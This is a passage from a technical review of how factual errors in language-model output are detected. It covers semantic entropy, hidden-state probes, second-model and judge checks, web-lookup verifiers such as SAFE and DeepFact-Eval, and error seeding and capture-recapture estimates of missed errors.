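| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors poorly almost by definition, because their entropy should be about zero. Suppose every such error and 92% of the right answers score exactly zero. When each error is paired with each right answer, the detector ties on 92% of the pairs and ranks the right answer as more suspicious in the other 8%. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is 0.46. In the other tests, with four models and two datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

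The second and third methods in the table don't compare repeated answers, so the definition didn't guarantee that they would do worse. Their drop in performance shows that a model also tends to assign higher probabilities to the wrong answers it repeats and is more likely to endorse them when asked.

One possible remedy is to train models so that their wrong answers vary more. Li and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B ten times on each question in a reading-comprehension dataset and found that it produced identical text every time for about 12% of its errors. They then trained models on several wordings of each right answer. After this training, the wording of answers varied more for all questions, but variation in meaning increased mainly when the model was wrong. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.778 to 0.807, and to 0.816 with a different form of the training.

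Some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the varied wordings. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, ordinary training with one wording per answer raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and training with varied wordings raised it to 0.805. Training can also change which questions a model gets wrong, so the errors to be detected can differ before and after training.

### Probes of a model's internal states

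Before a language model chooses its next word, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small program trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. Tan and colleagues train their probe on many answers already marked right or wrong, using the hidden states at the end of each answer.

Probes were the best single-model method on self-consistent errors. Across the four models and two datasets, their AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. A model's hidden states can therefore contain some sign of an error even when its answer never changes. AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the probes were trained on the other dataset. This second test is closer to ordinary use, where nobody has labeled examples of the kind of error they are looking for.

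In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) compare each word fragment of a small model's output with a stronger model's answer to the same question, and learn which of the small model's hidden states occur when the two agree. After this training, the stronger model is no longer needed. The resulting scores added useful information on medical questions and short programs, but results in mathematics were mixed. Because training treats the stronger model's answer as the reference, an error that both models make looks like reliable output at that stage.

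Step-by-step reasoning can weaken these internal signals. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Reasoning before answering raised its accuracy from 67% to 88%, but the AUROC of a detector based on answer probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The model also assigned high probabilities to its remaining wrong answers more often. In the study's wider tests, methods that compare repeated answers held up better than those based on internal states or the model's stated certainty.

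### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

The last two rows of the table of AUROC values give results obtained with a second model. Tan and colleagues fed the question and the first model's answer into the second model, trained another probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC for every model and dataset they tested. Earlier methods compared answers sampled from two models, which takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question, whereas the second probe requires the other model to read the answer only once.

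The second model might improve the results because it is better at detecting errors or because it detects different ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues report results that help separate these explanations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe of that model had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.813, but the two together reached 0.845, so the smaller model contributed different information. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC rose to 0.869. The best weighting gave the original model no weight, which suggests that this improvement came from the second model's greater ability.

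The researchers expected a second model to help because they had found that different models' self-consistent errors overlapped little. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6%. The published version compares Qwen2.5-7B with five other models and reports overlaps between 5.4% and 28.7%. The overlap was highest with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family.

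Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much more agreement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33%. In the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

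Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, starts with how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance. This matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, however different their mistakes are. With c for the observed rate of agreement and e for the rate expected by chance,

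CAPA = (c − e) / (1 − e)

A CAPA value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to every option, so two models don't count as opposites when one is 51% sure of an option and the other is 49% sure.

These studies count different things, so their results can all be correct. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each gets 200 wrong. They are both wrong on 100 questions and choose the same wrong option on 50 of these. Of A's errors, 80 are self-consistent, and B gives the same wrong answer every time on 8 of those.

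| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: same wrong answer when both are wrong | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Tan and colleagues: A's self-consistent errors that B also repeats | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| CAPA | (0.750 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.28 |
| All of A's errors that B shares | 50 of 200 | 25% |

The last row is the relevant one when someone asks B the same questions and flags any disagreement. This check would catch 150 of A's 200 errors, a recall of 75%. It would also flag 100 questions that A got right, so its precision would be 60%. If the two models' errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the models would share only about 13 errors, and recall would be 93%.

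Kim and colleagues' measure understates how useful a second model is, because it leaves out the questions that the second model gets right. Tan and colleagues' measure can overstate it, because a second model may give the same wrong answer once without repeating it every time. The format of the questions also matters, because two models can easily give the same wrong answer by chance when there are only three wrong options, but rarely when they write their own answers, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

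Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will seem to share a mistake. Questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, which could explain part of the higher agreement among them.

Genuine shared errors are also likely, since models learn from much of the same text. One model that Tan and colleagues tested kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal. They found the same mistake on several websites, and any model trained on those pages could learn it.

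A second model can also judge the first model's answer without answering the question separately. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers 39 models gave to difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family. The smaller model got only 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. If it was about as accurate when writing its own answers, the judge must have accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong ones, so the judge's recall (the share of wrong answers it caught) was at most 49%. The same judge accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which got 51% right on the multiple-choice version. Under the same assumption, the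 judge's recall on those answers was at most 67%.

Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of more accurate models, because right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. A weaker model's answers alone are therefore a poor way to find a stronger model's errors, although its hidden states may still add information, as Llama-3.2-3B's did.

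All these measurements of shared errors come from models released before mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on the leading models of 2026. Even Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments used Llama-3, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5. If the trends in the older models have continued, asking a model the same question again now finds a smaller share of its errors than before, and a second model of similar ability is more likely to share the errors that repetition misses.

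## Experiments that look claims up in outside sources

Looking a claim up in an outside source, such as a company register or a film's cast list, can expose errors that a model repeats every time. It can also expose errors that a second model may share, because the source doesn't depend on what either model learned. Most of the verifiers that researchers have built to automate this check work in five steps, and an error can slip through at each one. They split an output into claims, reword each claim so that it makes sense alone, search for evidence, judge the claim against that evidence, and add up the verdicts.

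### One claim through the five steps

In *TruthTorchLM*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe a software library of more than 30 error-detection methods. Their paper includes a biography of the actor Andrew Shue that Llama-3-8B wrote. The biography lists Andrew Clark in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club* as one of Shue's roles, but Emilio Estevez played that character.

GPT-4o-mini split the biography into 25 claims. One was about *The Breakfast Club*, but GPT-4o-mini left out the description of Clark as a popular student. It also left out the statement that another of Shue's characters was the older brother of a television series' main characters. A verifier can't check omitted claims, so any error in these details would go unnoticed.

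The claim must also make sense on its own. The biography's list of roles calls the actor only "Shue", and GPT-4o-mini added his first name, which makes a search easier. Rewording matters more when a text only implies a claim. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that look for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments on scientific papers. A reviewer who asks "Did the authors test other models?" implies that they didn't. Jev, a cheap program that estimates the probability that a statement holds in a document, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, on whole comments about language-processing papers. When GPT-5.5 first rewrote each comment as explicit statements, without seeing the paper, Jev's AUROC rose to between 0.63 and 0.64.

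Next, the verifier writes a search query and collects web pages, or just the short extracts (snippets) that a search engine displays. The cast list of *The Breakfast Club* would reveal the error about Shue, but a page about Shue himself probably wouldn't, because biographies don't list films the person wasn't in.

A language model then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. It should reject the claim if it has the cast list, and answer "not enough information" if it has nothing relevant. But *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that verifiers often still give a definite verdict when the evidence is taken away. They rely partly on what they learned in training, so a verifier that has learned the same falsehood as the model that made the claim may confirm it whatever the search returned.

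Finally, the program adds up the verdicts. If the film role were the only false claim among the 25, the biography would score 96%, however serious the error was. The program also counts "Andrew Shue is a producer" and "Andrew Shue has worked as a producer" as separate claims. Song and colleagues keep true claims from diluting a false one by giving each comment the score of its least credible statement.

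### FActScore and SAFE

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. It splits a text into small claims and calculates the share that a reliable source such as Wikipedia supports, according to *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026). This works for people and places with a good Wikipedia article, but it doesn't settle how to treat true claims that the article omits.

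SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims using Google Search. For each claim, a language model writes a series of queries and then judges the claim from the snippets in the search results. SAFE's verdicts matched crowdworkers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements with full internet access and judged SAFE correct in 76 of them. The crowdworkers had checked the claims against Wikipedia, so SAFE may have been right in some of these cases because it could search more widely.

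This procedure gives only a minimum for SAFE's error rate. If the 100 cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on 24% of the disagreements, or about 7% of all claims. Any mistakes that SAFE and the crowdworkers shared would add to that rate, but the researchers didn't recheck the claims on which the two agreed.

Other researchers have since treated SAFE's verdicts as the correct answers when testing error detectors. Yaldiz and colleagues did so for about 3,000 claims from biographies because no other answers were available. Such a test penalizes a detector for correctly flagging an error that SAFE missed.

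### Verifiers on deep research reports

SAFE's designers intended it for simple facts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested it on deep research reports, which are long reports that a language model writes after searching the web and reading what it finds. They also tested three related tools: FactCheck-GPT, which proposes corrections as well as verdicts; VeriScore, which checks only verifiable statements; and FIRE, which keeps searching until it reaches a confident verdict.

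The test set had 621 sentences from 15 reports, and the researchers had written errors into 120 of the sentences. A sentence counted as supported only if the evidence supported every part of it. All others counted as unsupported, whether the evidence contradicted them or was inconclusive, so some of them may be true.

SAFE's verdicts were right for 55.9% of the sentences. FIRE was the best of the older tools, at 58.5%. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, reached 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

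Huang and colleagues also report precision and recall, but for supported claims. SAFE's recall of 40.6% is therefore the share of supported claims it accepted, not the share of errors it found. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the figures for unsupported claims. SAFE's three figures imply that about 612 of every 1,000 claims were supported and 388 were not. SAFE accepted 248 of the supported claims and 77 of the unsupported ones. It flagged the other 675, of which 311 were unsupported. Its recall for unsupported claims was therefore 311 out of 388, or 80%, and its precision was 311 out of 675, or 46%.

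The last two columns of this table show the same calculation for each verifier. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 44% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 61% | 44% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 46% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 59% | 47% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 93% |
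| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 76% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 75% | 79% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 86% |

All the verifiers except the last used GPT-4.1. The table omits SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, because its published figures imply a share of supported claims very different from that in the other rows.

SAFE and the other older tools mostly err by rejecting claims that the literature supports. A claim in a research report seldom matches a single sentence in a source, because the evidence may be spread over a whole paper. When these tools find no matching snippet, they often label the claim unsupported. SAFE catches 80% of the unsupported claims largely because it rejects two thirds of all claims. Rejecting every claim would have caught 100% with a precision of 39%, not far below SAFE's 46%.

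GPT-Researcher, a program for writing research reports, has the opposite weakness. It accepts a claim when it finds documents on the same topic, even if they don't support the details. It therefore accepted almost all the supported claims, but also 78% of the unsupported ones. A larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim without making it more accurate. Its accuracy was 13 points higher than SAFE's even though it caught only about a quarter as many unsupported claims, so accuracy alone doesn't show how well a program finds errors.

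To address both problems, DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what the claim means, then writes several search queries and has a language model summarise the documents it finds. Since a summary can omit the deciding detail, it also queries each document with specific follow-up questions. It repeats the search if the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows.

Checking a claim this way costs about $1.16 with GPT-4.1, or nearly $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking ten related claims together lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but it also lowers the share of unsupported claims caught from about 75% to 56%, a large loss for someone trying to find errors. Accuracy falls by only 7 points, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal.

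DeepFact-Eval may also have had an advantage in this test. Experts made the final decisions on the answer key, but they revised it after reading the verdicts and evidence of several verifiers, including DeepFact-Eval with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Without such help, the experts had correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims.

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on existing datasets. It agreed with the dataset labels on 84.6% of claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench. After reviewing the disagreements, they attributed many to problems with the datasets and raised their accuracy estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. As with SAFE, a review limited to disagreements can't find errors that the verifier and the labels share.

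Errors may also be much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false and DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 performed as it did here, it would catch about 38 of the 50. It would also flag about 112 of the 950 true claims, so only about a quarter of the claims it flagged would be false.

### Checking against a document already in hand

Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 each reviewer's comment together with the paper it was about, so the model always had the evidence and did not need to search for it. Its AUROC was still only 0.63 for language-processing papers, 0.67 for machine learning and 0.68 for the natural sciences.

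In one case, a reviewer complained that the authors had tested their method only on Gopher, a model that outsiders couldn't use. But Section 5.6 of the paper mentions results with a publicly available model, OPT-6B, and refers readers to an appendix. To catch the reviewer's error, a verifier has to connect the complaint with one sentence in a long document.

These comments are a hard test because many of the errors come from an expert reviewer misreading or overlooking something. Some of the labels are also uncertain. For the natural sciences, GPT-5.5 decided which of the mistakes experts found were factual. Two authors repeated part of this work, and they agreed with GPT-5.5 and with each other well but not perfectly. Errors in the labels may therefore be part of the reason the AUROC is low.

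Claims are much easier to judge when they are short and explicit. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* that their claim verifier was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia's content, and 87.3% of the time on the scientific claims of SciFact-Open. A verifier's results on simple encyclopedic facts are therefore weak evidence of how many errors it would miss in a technical report.

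### Lookup and consistency checks on the same outputs

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested lookup and consistency checks on the same 600 answers from four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Comparing five sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.638, and asking the model to rate its own claims gave 0.688. The lookup method retrieved passages for each claim and used another program to judge whether they implied it. Its AUROC was 0.454, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and Cherif concludes that the approach is "fundamentally ineffective" for the output of small models.

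The details suggest a fault in the implementation instead. The lookup method gave nearly every answer, right or wrong, a suspicion score of about 0.94. Under the paper's formula, a score that high means the program found almost no support for these answers. Either the search returned the wrong passages or the judging program failed to recognise support in the right ones. Cherif lists Google's search service as one of the sources but also reports no fees for such services, so it is unclear how the searches worked.

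Cherif also reversed the lookup scores after finding that they tended to be higher for right answers. Reversing scores changes an AUROC of 0.546 to 0.454, so the original scores must have been slightly better than chance across all 600 answers. Semantic entropy also did badly, with an AUROC of 0.527 compared with the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found for larger models. The study is therefore weak evidence against lookup in general.

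Yaldiz and colleagues provide a better comparison, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and two stronger models. Their lookup method checks each answer with a Google search. These are the AUROC values:

| Model that answered | Google search | Semantic entropy | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.779 | 0.813 | 0.836 |

Lookup still came last, but its result for GPT-4o-mini was close to that of semantic entropy. The two methods tied at 0.673 for that model on a second measure, which reflects how much accuracy improves as a user rejects the most suspicious answers.

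Trivia questions suit consistency checks. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 79% of a similar Llama model's TriviaQA errors changed when they repeated the question. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report separate results for self-consistent errors, which stay the same when the question is repeated, so we can't tell from their overall AUROC whether lookup found them.

Lookup could catch fewer errors overall than a consistency check and still be worth adding, because it can catch errors the check misses. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 100 errors, 70 unstable and 30 self-consistent. A consistency check catches 60 of the unstable errors and none of the self-consistent ones. Lookup catches half of each kind, 50 in total. If the two methods' misses are independent among the unstable errors, lookup adds 5 of the 10 unstable errors that the consistency check missed and 15 of the self-consistent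 ones, so together they catch 80. An experiment could measure the real numbers by testing both methods on each kind of error.

To isolate the effect of search, Vazhentsev and colleagues had three small models rate the same claims from nine datasets, first from memory and then with five Google snippets per claim. Search raised the average AUROC from 0.720 to 0.775. GPT-4.1 reached 0.840 from memory, so on these claims, using a model with more knowledge helped more than giving the small models a few snippets. The study reports no result for GPT-4.1 with search, so it doesn't show how much search would help a more knowledgeable model. It also excludes sampling methods, because they need the question that produced each claim.

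A more elaborate search can help much more. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a verifier that searches the live web and uses Qwen3-4B, a small model. On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that people had already fact-checked, the verifier was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Qwen3-4B alone and 53.2% for the much larger GPT-4o. The web probably has more evidence about claims that attract fact-checkers than about most claims in a model's output, so the gain may be smaller on other claims.

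### Missing, outdated and wrong sources

Even a lookup that works perfectly is limited by what has been published. Suppose an output contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the available sources settle 70% of the true claims and of the false ones. If the verifier flags only contradicted claims, it catches 7 of the 10 errors and raises no false alarms. If it also flags every claim the sources don't settle, it catches all 10 errors but flags 27 true claims, and its precision falls to 27%. SAFE's results on research reports resemble those of the second policy.

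Invented events are particularly hard to contradict. If a model makes up an award for the manufacturing firm in the earlier example, no page will say that the firm didn't win it. Finding no mention of the award is evidence against it only if the source would have mentioned a real one. A complete list of winners would settle the question, but a lack of coverage in the local newspaper would mean little.

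Sources also go out of date. If the firm moved from Lyon to Grenoble, an old trade directory might still list Lyon and confirm the model's error. The verifier's memory can be outdated too. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) introduces a test with over 7,000 claims on which a verifier's memory conflicts with the retrieved text. Some conflicts arise because the facts changed over time, and the researchers created others using counterfactual information. A verifier can't simply always follow the text, which may be false, or always follow its memory, which may predate recent news.

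Many checks of research reports test only whether the cited sources support the claims. Zhan and colleagues used this approach on six deep research agents. They found that 7% to 21% of the agents' claims were misattributed, meaning that the cited source didn't support the claim but another document the agent had retrieved did. Another 10% to 15% were fabricated, meaning that none of the retrieved documents supported them. The researchers chose tasks that tend to cause such failures, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

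Neither figure is a count of false claims. A fabricated claim can be true by luck or because the model learned it in training, and a claim that faithfully repeats a mistaken source passes the check. Huang and colleagues searched beyond the cited sources because a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively. Even then, a verifier can only compare a claim with what others have written. It can't run a new experiment when the literature doesn't address the claim or is wrong about it.

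Wrong sources are most harmful when they contain the same mistake as the model. One of Tan and colleagues' models kept repeating that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal. Some websites contain the same error, and a verifier that retrieved them would confirm the model's answer. Lookup is supposed to catch errors that a model repeats consistently, but it fails here because the model probably learned the falsehood from the same web that the verifier searches.

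Models can also write these sources. If someone publishes the profile that places the firm in Lyon, a later search may return it as evidence. Ten websites that copied the profile would look like ten independent sources, although all depend on one model's answer. Limiting the search to academic literature doesn't remove the problem, because invented references have already reached published papers. None of the comparisons above measured how often a verifier accepted a false claim because another model had written the evidence.

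## Planted errors and estimates of what every checker missed

The errors a verifier misses don't appear in its list of flagged claims, but researchers can estimate how many there are. They can plant a known number of errors and see how many the verifier finds, or compare what two checkers found in the same text.

### Planting known errors

Suppose an editor secretly adds 20 false claims to a long report and gives it to a checker. The checker finds 15 of them, along with 30 errors that were already in the report. It has found 75% of the planted errors. If it also found 75% of the real ones, the report had 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors, and 10 of them are still there.

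Programmers call this method error seeding and usually credit it to Harlan Mills, who proposed it at IBM in the early 1970s. He suggested adding known bugs to a program before testing it, then using the share of those bugs that testers found to estimate how many original bugs were left.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. A checker that finds 15 of 20 could easily have a true recall between 53% and 89%, which would mean between 34 and 56 real errors. Planting 200 errors and finding 150 would narrow the range to between 37 and 44, but 200 extra false claims in a report might make the checker more careful than usual.

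Planting more errors doesn't improve the estimate if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. If the checker finds 75% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, then there were 75 real errors and 45 remain. The editor would still estimate 40 real errors with 10 remaining, because the editor can measure the detection rate only for planted errors. People often plant an error by changing a name or a number in a true sentence, so there is usually a source that contradicts the new version. A model's own errors can be harder to contradict, especially if websites contain the same mistake.

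The same calculation can be applied to the published AI papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked. If the 263 confirmed mistakes were all that their checker found in the 60 papers, its 60% recall on planted mistakes implies about 438 mistakes in total, of which it missed about 175. But the researchers couldn't measure whether the planted mistakes were as hard to find as the mistakes already in the papers.

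### Comparing the lists of two checkers

The other method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Suppose checker X finds 40 errors in a report, checker Y finds 30 without seeing X's list, and 20 errors are on both lists. Y found 20 of X's 40 errors, so Y's recall seems to be about 50%. In that case Y's 30 errors are half of the total, which is 60. Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so 10 remain. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of errors on both, the estimated total is

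N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Biologists invented the method to count animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. A biologist catches some animals, tags and releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch has tags. When the method is applied to errors in a report, the errors on X's list correspond to the tagged animals.

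Webster and Kemp point out that the same calculation works for any search by two people. It can also estimate the number of faults in a large codebase, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018). *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that inspectors of manufactured goods can use it too, if they record how many defects each found alone and how many both found.

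Short lists make the estimate unstable. If X finds six errors and Y finds five, the estimate is 30 when one error appears on both lists and 15 when two do. Webster and Kemp also calculate that the commonly used formulas often underestimate the total.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two checkers' misses are independent. The table shows how much this matters by applying the formula to three versions of the earlier example of two checkers who each miss 20 of 100 errors.

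| How the checkers' misses are related | Errors on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated errors left | Actual errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent, but half the errors are easy and half are hard | 68 | 94 | 2 | 8 |
| Both miss the same 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Checkers with the same blind spots produce similar lists of errors. The more similar the lists are, the fewer missed errors the formula estimates, so the estimate falls as shared blind spots cause the checkers to miss more.

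The estimate will be too low if neither checker can detect some of the errors. Suppose the report in the first example also contained 25 errors that no published source could contradict. Two checkers who rely on lookup would still produce lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 85. The estimate can also be much too high if X mostly looks for wrong citations and Y for wrong arithmetic, because their lists will barely overlap.

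Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the factual errors in language-model output. The nearest use is *Mark-Evaluate* (2020), which scores computer-generated text as a whole and doesn't count false claims. It treats a collection of texts as an animal population of known size, "captures" texts that are similar to each other, and checks how close the resulting estimate comes to the known size.

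### Testing experts with hidden errors

Researchers can also plant errors to test people. Huang and colleagues used planted errors to test the experts who wrote the answer key for DeepFact, their comparison of verifiers on deep research reports.

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as a first author in their area. They wrote six research questions on subjects they knew well, and three AI research systems produced reports on them. Each expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies five experts. The experts earned about $30 an hour on average, and full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

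Those hidden tests were 143 of the 621 claims in the test set, and the researchers knew the right verdict on each. For 23 of them, the right verdict was "supported". These 23 were narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic, and both a language model and a person had confirmed that the cited source supported them.

The researchers made the other 120 by altering real sentences from the reports to make them wrong. They based the changes on mistakes they had seen AI systems make in an earlier trial. Some changes credited findings to the wrong source. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, for example, the researchers swapped the names of two cited papers. Other changes distorted the evidence, as when "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (ARG means antibiotic resistance gene) became one per 300. A third group overstated a conclusion. One report described a learner's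 grit as one of several factors linked to better listening scores in a foreign language, and the altered version made it the primary factor.

Working alone, the experts gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the hidden claims, or 87 of 143, although they reported high confidence.

The experts' score mainly reflects how many planted errors they caught, because 84% of the hidden claims were wrong. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, well above the experts, without checking anything. But the experts didn't know the proportions, and that answer would have been wrong for most of the real claims, which were supported. The experts' recall was between 53% (64 of the 120 planted errors), if they judged all 23 supported claims correctly, and 73% (87 of 120), if they got all 23 wrong.

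The experts might catch more of the errors that models make naturally, because the researchers made the planted ones deliberately subtle. But the planted errors imitate real ones, and an expert could expose many of them by opening the cited paper. Faulty test claims don't seem to explain the low score either. About a month after the main study, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims and how they had made them, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts, though it is much easier to agree that a sentence is wrong after seeing what was changed.

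Another objection is that the experts had too little time. The project took just over 400 hours of expert work, and the first round accounted for about two thirds of the experts' time on the test set. Even if all 400 hours had gone into that set, the first round would have allowed only about 25 minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues found in their trial that a single difficult claim could take hours and that attention faded over long sessions. With unlimited time the experts would probably have scored higher. But few readers of a research report spend even 25 minutes on each claim, so the experts' low score may still overstate how well ordinary readers would do.

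### Experts as judges of a verifier's arguments

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. A verifier checks every claim and must submit its evidence and reasoning wherever its verdict differs from the current answer key. The expert weighs this submission against the reasons for the existing verdict and changes the key if the verifier's case is stronger. The researchers score the verifier only after these revisions, using the revised key.

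They repeated this three times with increasingly accurate verifiers. The experts didn't know how accurate each verifier was, and the researchers warned them that both the verifier's verdicts and their own could be wrong.

| Round | Verifier | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
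| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

By the end, the experts were right about 130 of the 143 hidden claims. Their recall on planted errors was between 89% and 100%, by the same reasoning as before.

This makes it possible to apply error seeding to the natural errors in the reports. Apart from the planted errors, the test set has 501 claims, and the final key marks 27% of them, about 135, as unsupported. If all of those verdicts are right and natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the true number of unsupported claims is between 135 and 152, so up to 17 could still be undetected. The 27% isn't a typical error rate for such reports, because the researchers chose important claims and claims that a program had marked as doubtful. It also includes claims on which the evidence was inconclusive.

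Huang and colleagues also recorded how the experts' verdicts changed. The percentages match the rise from 60.8% to 80.4%, so they appear to describe the first audit. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of claims.

| Expert at first | Verifier | Expert after the audit | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
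| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.0% | 0 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.0% | 0 |

The experts corrected a mistake because of the verifier in 22.4% of cases and adopted a mistake from it in 2.8%. These shares depend partly on how often each situation came up. The verifier was right and the expert initially wrong on 40 claims, and the expert accepted the correction on 32 of them (80%). On the 23 claims where the expert was initially right and the verifier wrong, the expert switched to the wrong answer on four (17%). The experts did more than copy the verifier, since they reached 80% accuracy using it and its own accuracy was about 73%.

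The procedure can't correct mistakes that the expert and the verifier share, as on the 16 claims both got wrong, because there is no dispute to settle. Such an error can be discovered only if a later verifier disagrees.

These numbers also allow a small test of capture-recapture, because the true total is known. If a correct verdict counts as a "capture", the experts captured 87 claims, the verifier captured 104, and both captured 64. The formula gives 87 × 104 / 64, or about 141, very close to the actual 143, so the experts' and the verifier's mistakes were close to independent. The test is rough because 23 of the 143 claims were true and all the errors were planted. Two language models might also overlap much more than a person and a model. Even two people weren't always independent in the researchers' trial, because a second expert from a slightly different specialty often deferred to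 the first.

The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the verifiers' arguments, because the experts also got another look at the disputed claims, and no comparison group looked again without a verifier's help. In a simulation based on the same data, settling a quarter of the disputes in each round gave 76.2% accuracy after three rounds, while settling three quarters gave 89.5%.

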